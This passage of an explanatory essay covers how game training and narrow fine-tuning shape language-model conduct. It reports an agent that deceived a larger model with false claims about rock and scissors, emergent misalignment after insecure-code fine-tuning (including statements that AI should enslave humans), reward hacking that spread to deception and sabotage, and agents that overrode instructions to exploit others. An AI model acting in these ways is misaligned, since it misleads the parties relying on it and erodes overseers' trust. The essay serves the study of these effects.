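In the most worrying result, an agent trained for points against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted these claims. A new agent that trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead. The familiar prediction that selfish learners end up defecting thus also holds for language models in richer games. But Piche and colleagues tested each agent only in the game it had trained on, so they did not find out whether an agent that learned to lie about rock and scissors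 became less honest elsewhere.

### When narrow training spreads harm

Training a language model on games may change its conduct elsewhere, since training on another narrow task has done so. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training on the same code did not cause this broad change when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

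The comparison suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly supply bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) later supported this explanation. It found that an internal pattern linked to a "toxic persona" became more active in misaligned models, and that training on a few hundred benign examples could restore good behavior. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reported a related effect. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive and sabotage, but this increase was much smaller when its training instructions said that cheating was acceptable.

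This work makes the hopeful results about games more plausible. If training on a few thousand pieces of code can change how a model answers unrelated questions, training on a numerical game could conceivably reduce harmful actions elsewhere. The same mechanism makes selfish training riskier. Tennant and colleagues found that their selfish models still tended to defect against a cooperator when the prompt gave no payoffs, and they warn that selfishness learned in one scenario may appear in others. Their checks on labels make the defection weak evidence for that warning, but an agent that learns to deceive a trusting partner is closer to Betley and colleagues' model than these selfish models are, because in both cases the other party relies on something false.

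Training a model to defect may not have the same effect. An agent told to get the highest score is following instructions when it defects, like an assistant asked to write insecure code for a class. Developers might therefore limit the spread of selfish play by telling the model that the game permits bluffing. But telling a model that the game requires cooperation could also limit the spread of good conduct, since the model would have less reason to cooperate elsewhere. Training may be most likely to improve a model's general conduct when it presents cooperation as the model's own choice, and selfish training presented that way would carry the greatest risk.

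Good conduct that carries over from games can also conflict with instructions. The fine-tuned agents in Sugarscape traded successfully even when prompted to exploit others. This is useful if someone is trying to misuse the agent, but a company that legitimately wants a tough negotiator might find that its agent concedes too much.

A good effect might not last, either. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training removed cooperative tendencies that the models had acquired earlier, and OpenAI's researchers reversed a broad change in behavior with relatively few examples. A model that became less harmful after training on public goods games could lose the benefit if its next round of training rewarded it only for winning negotiations.
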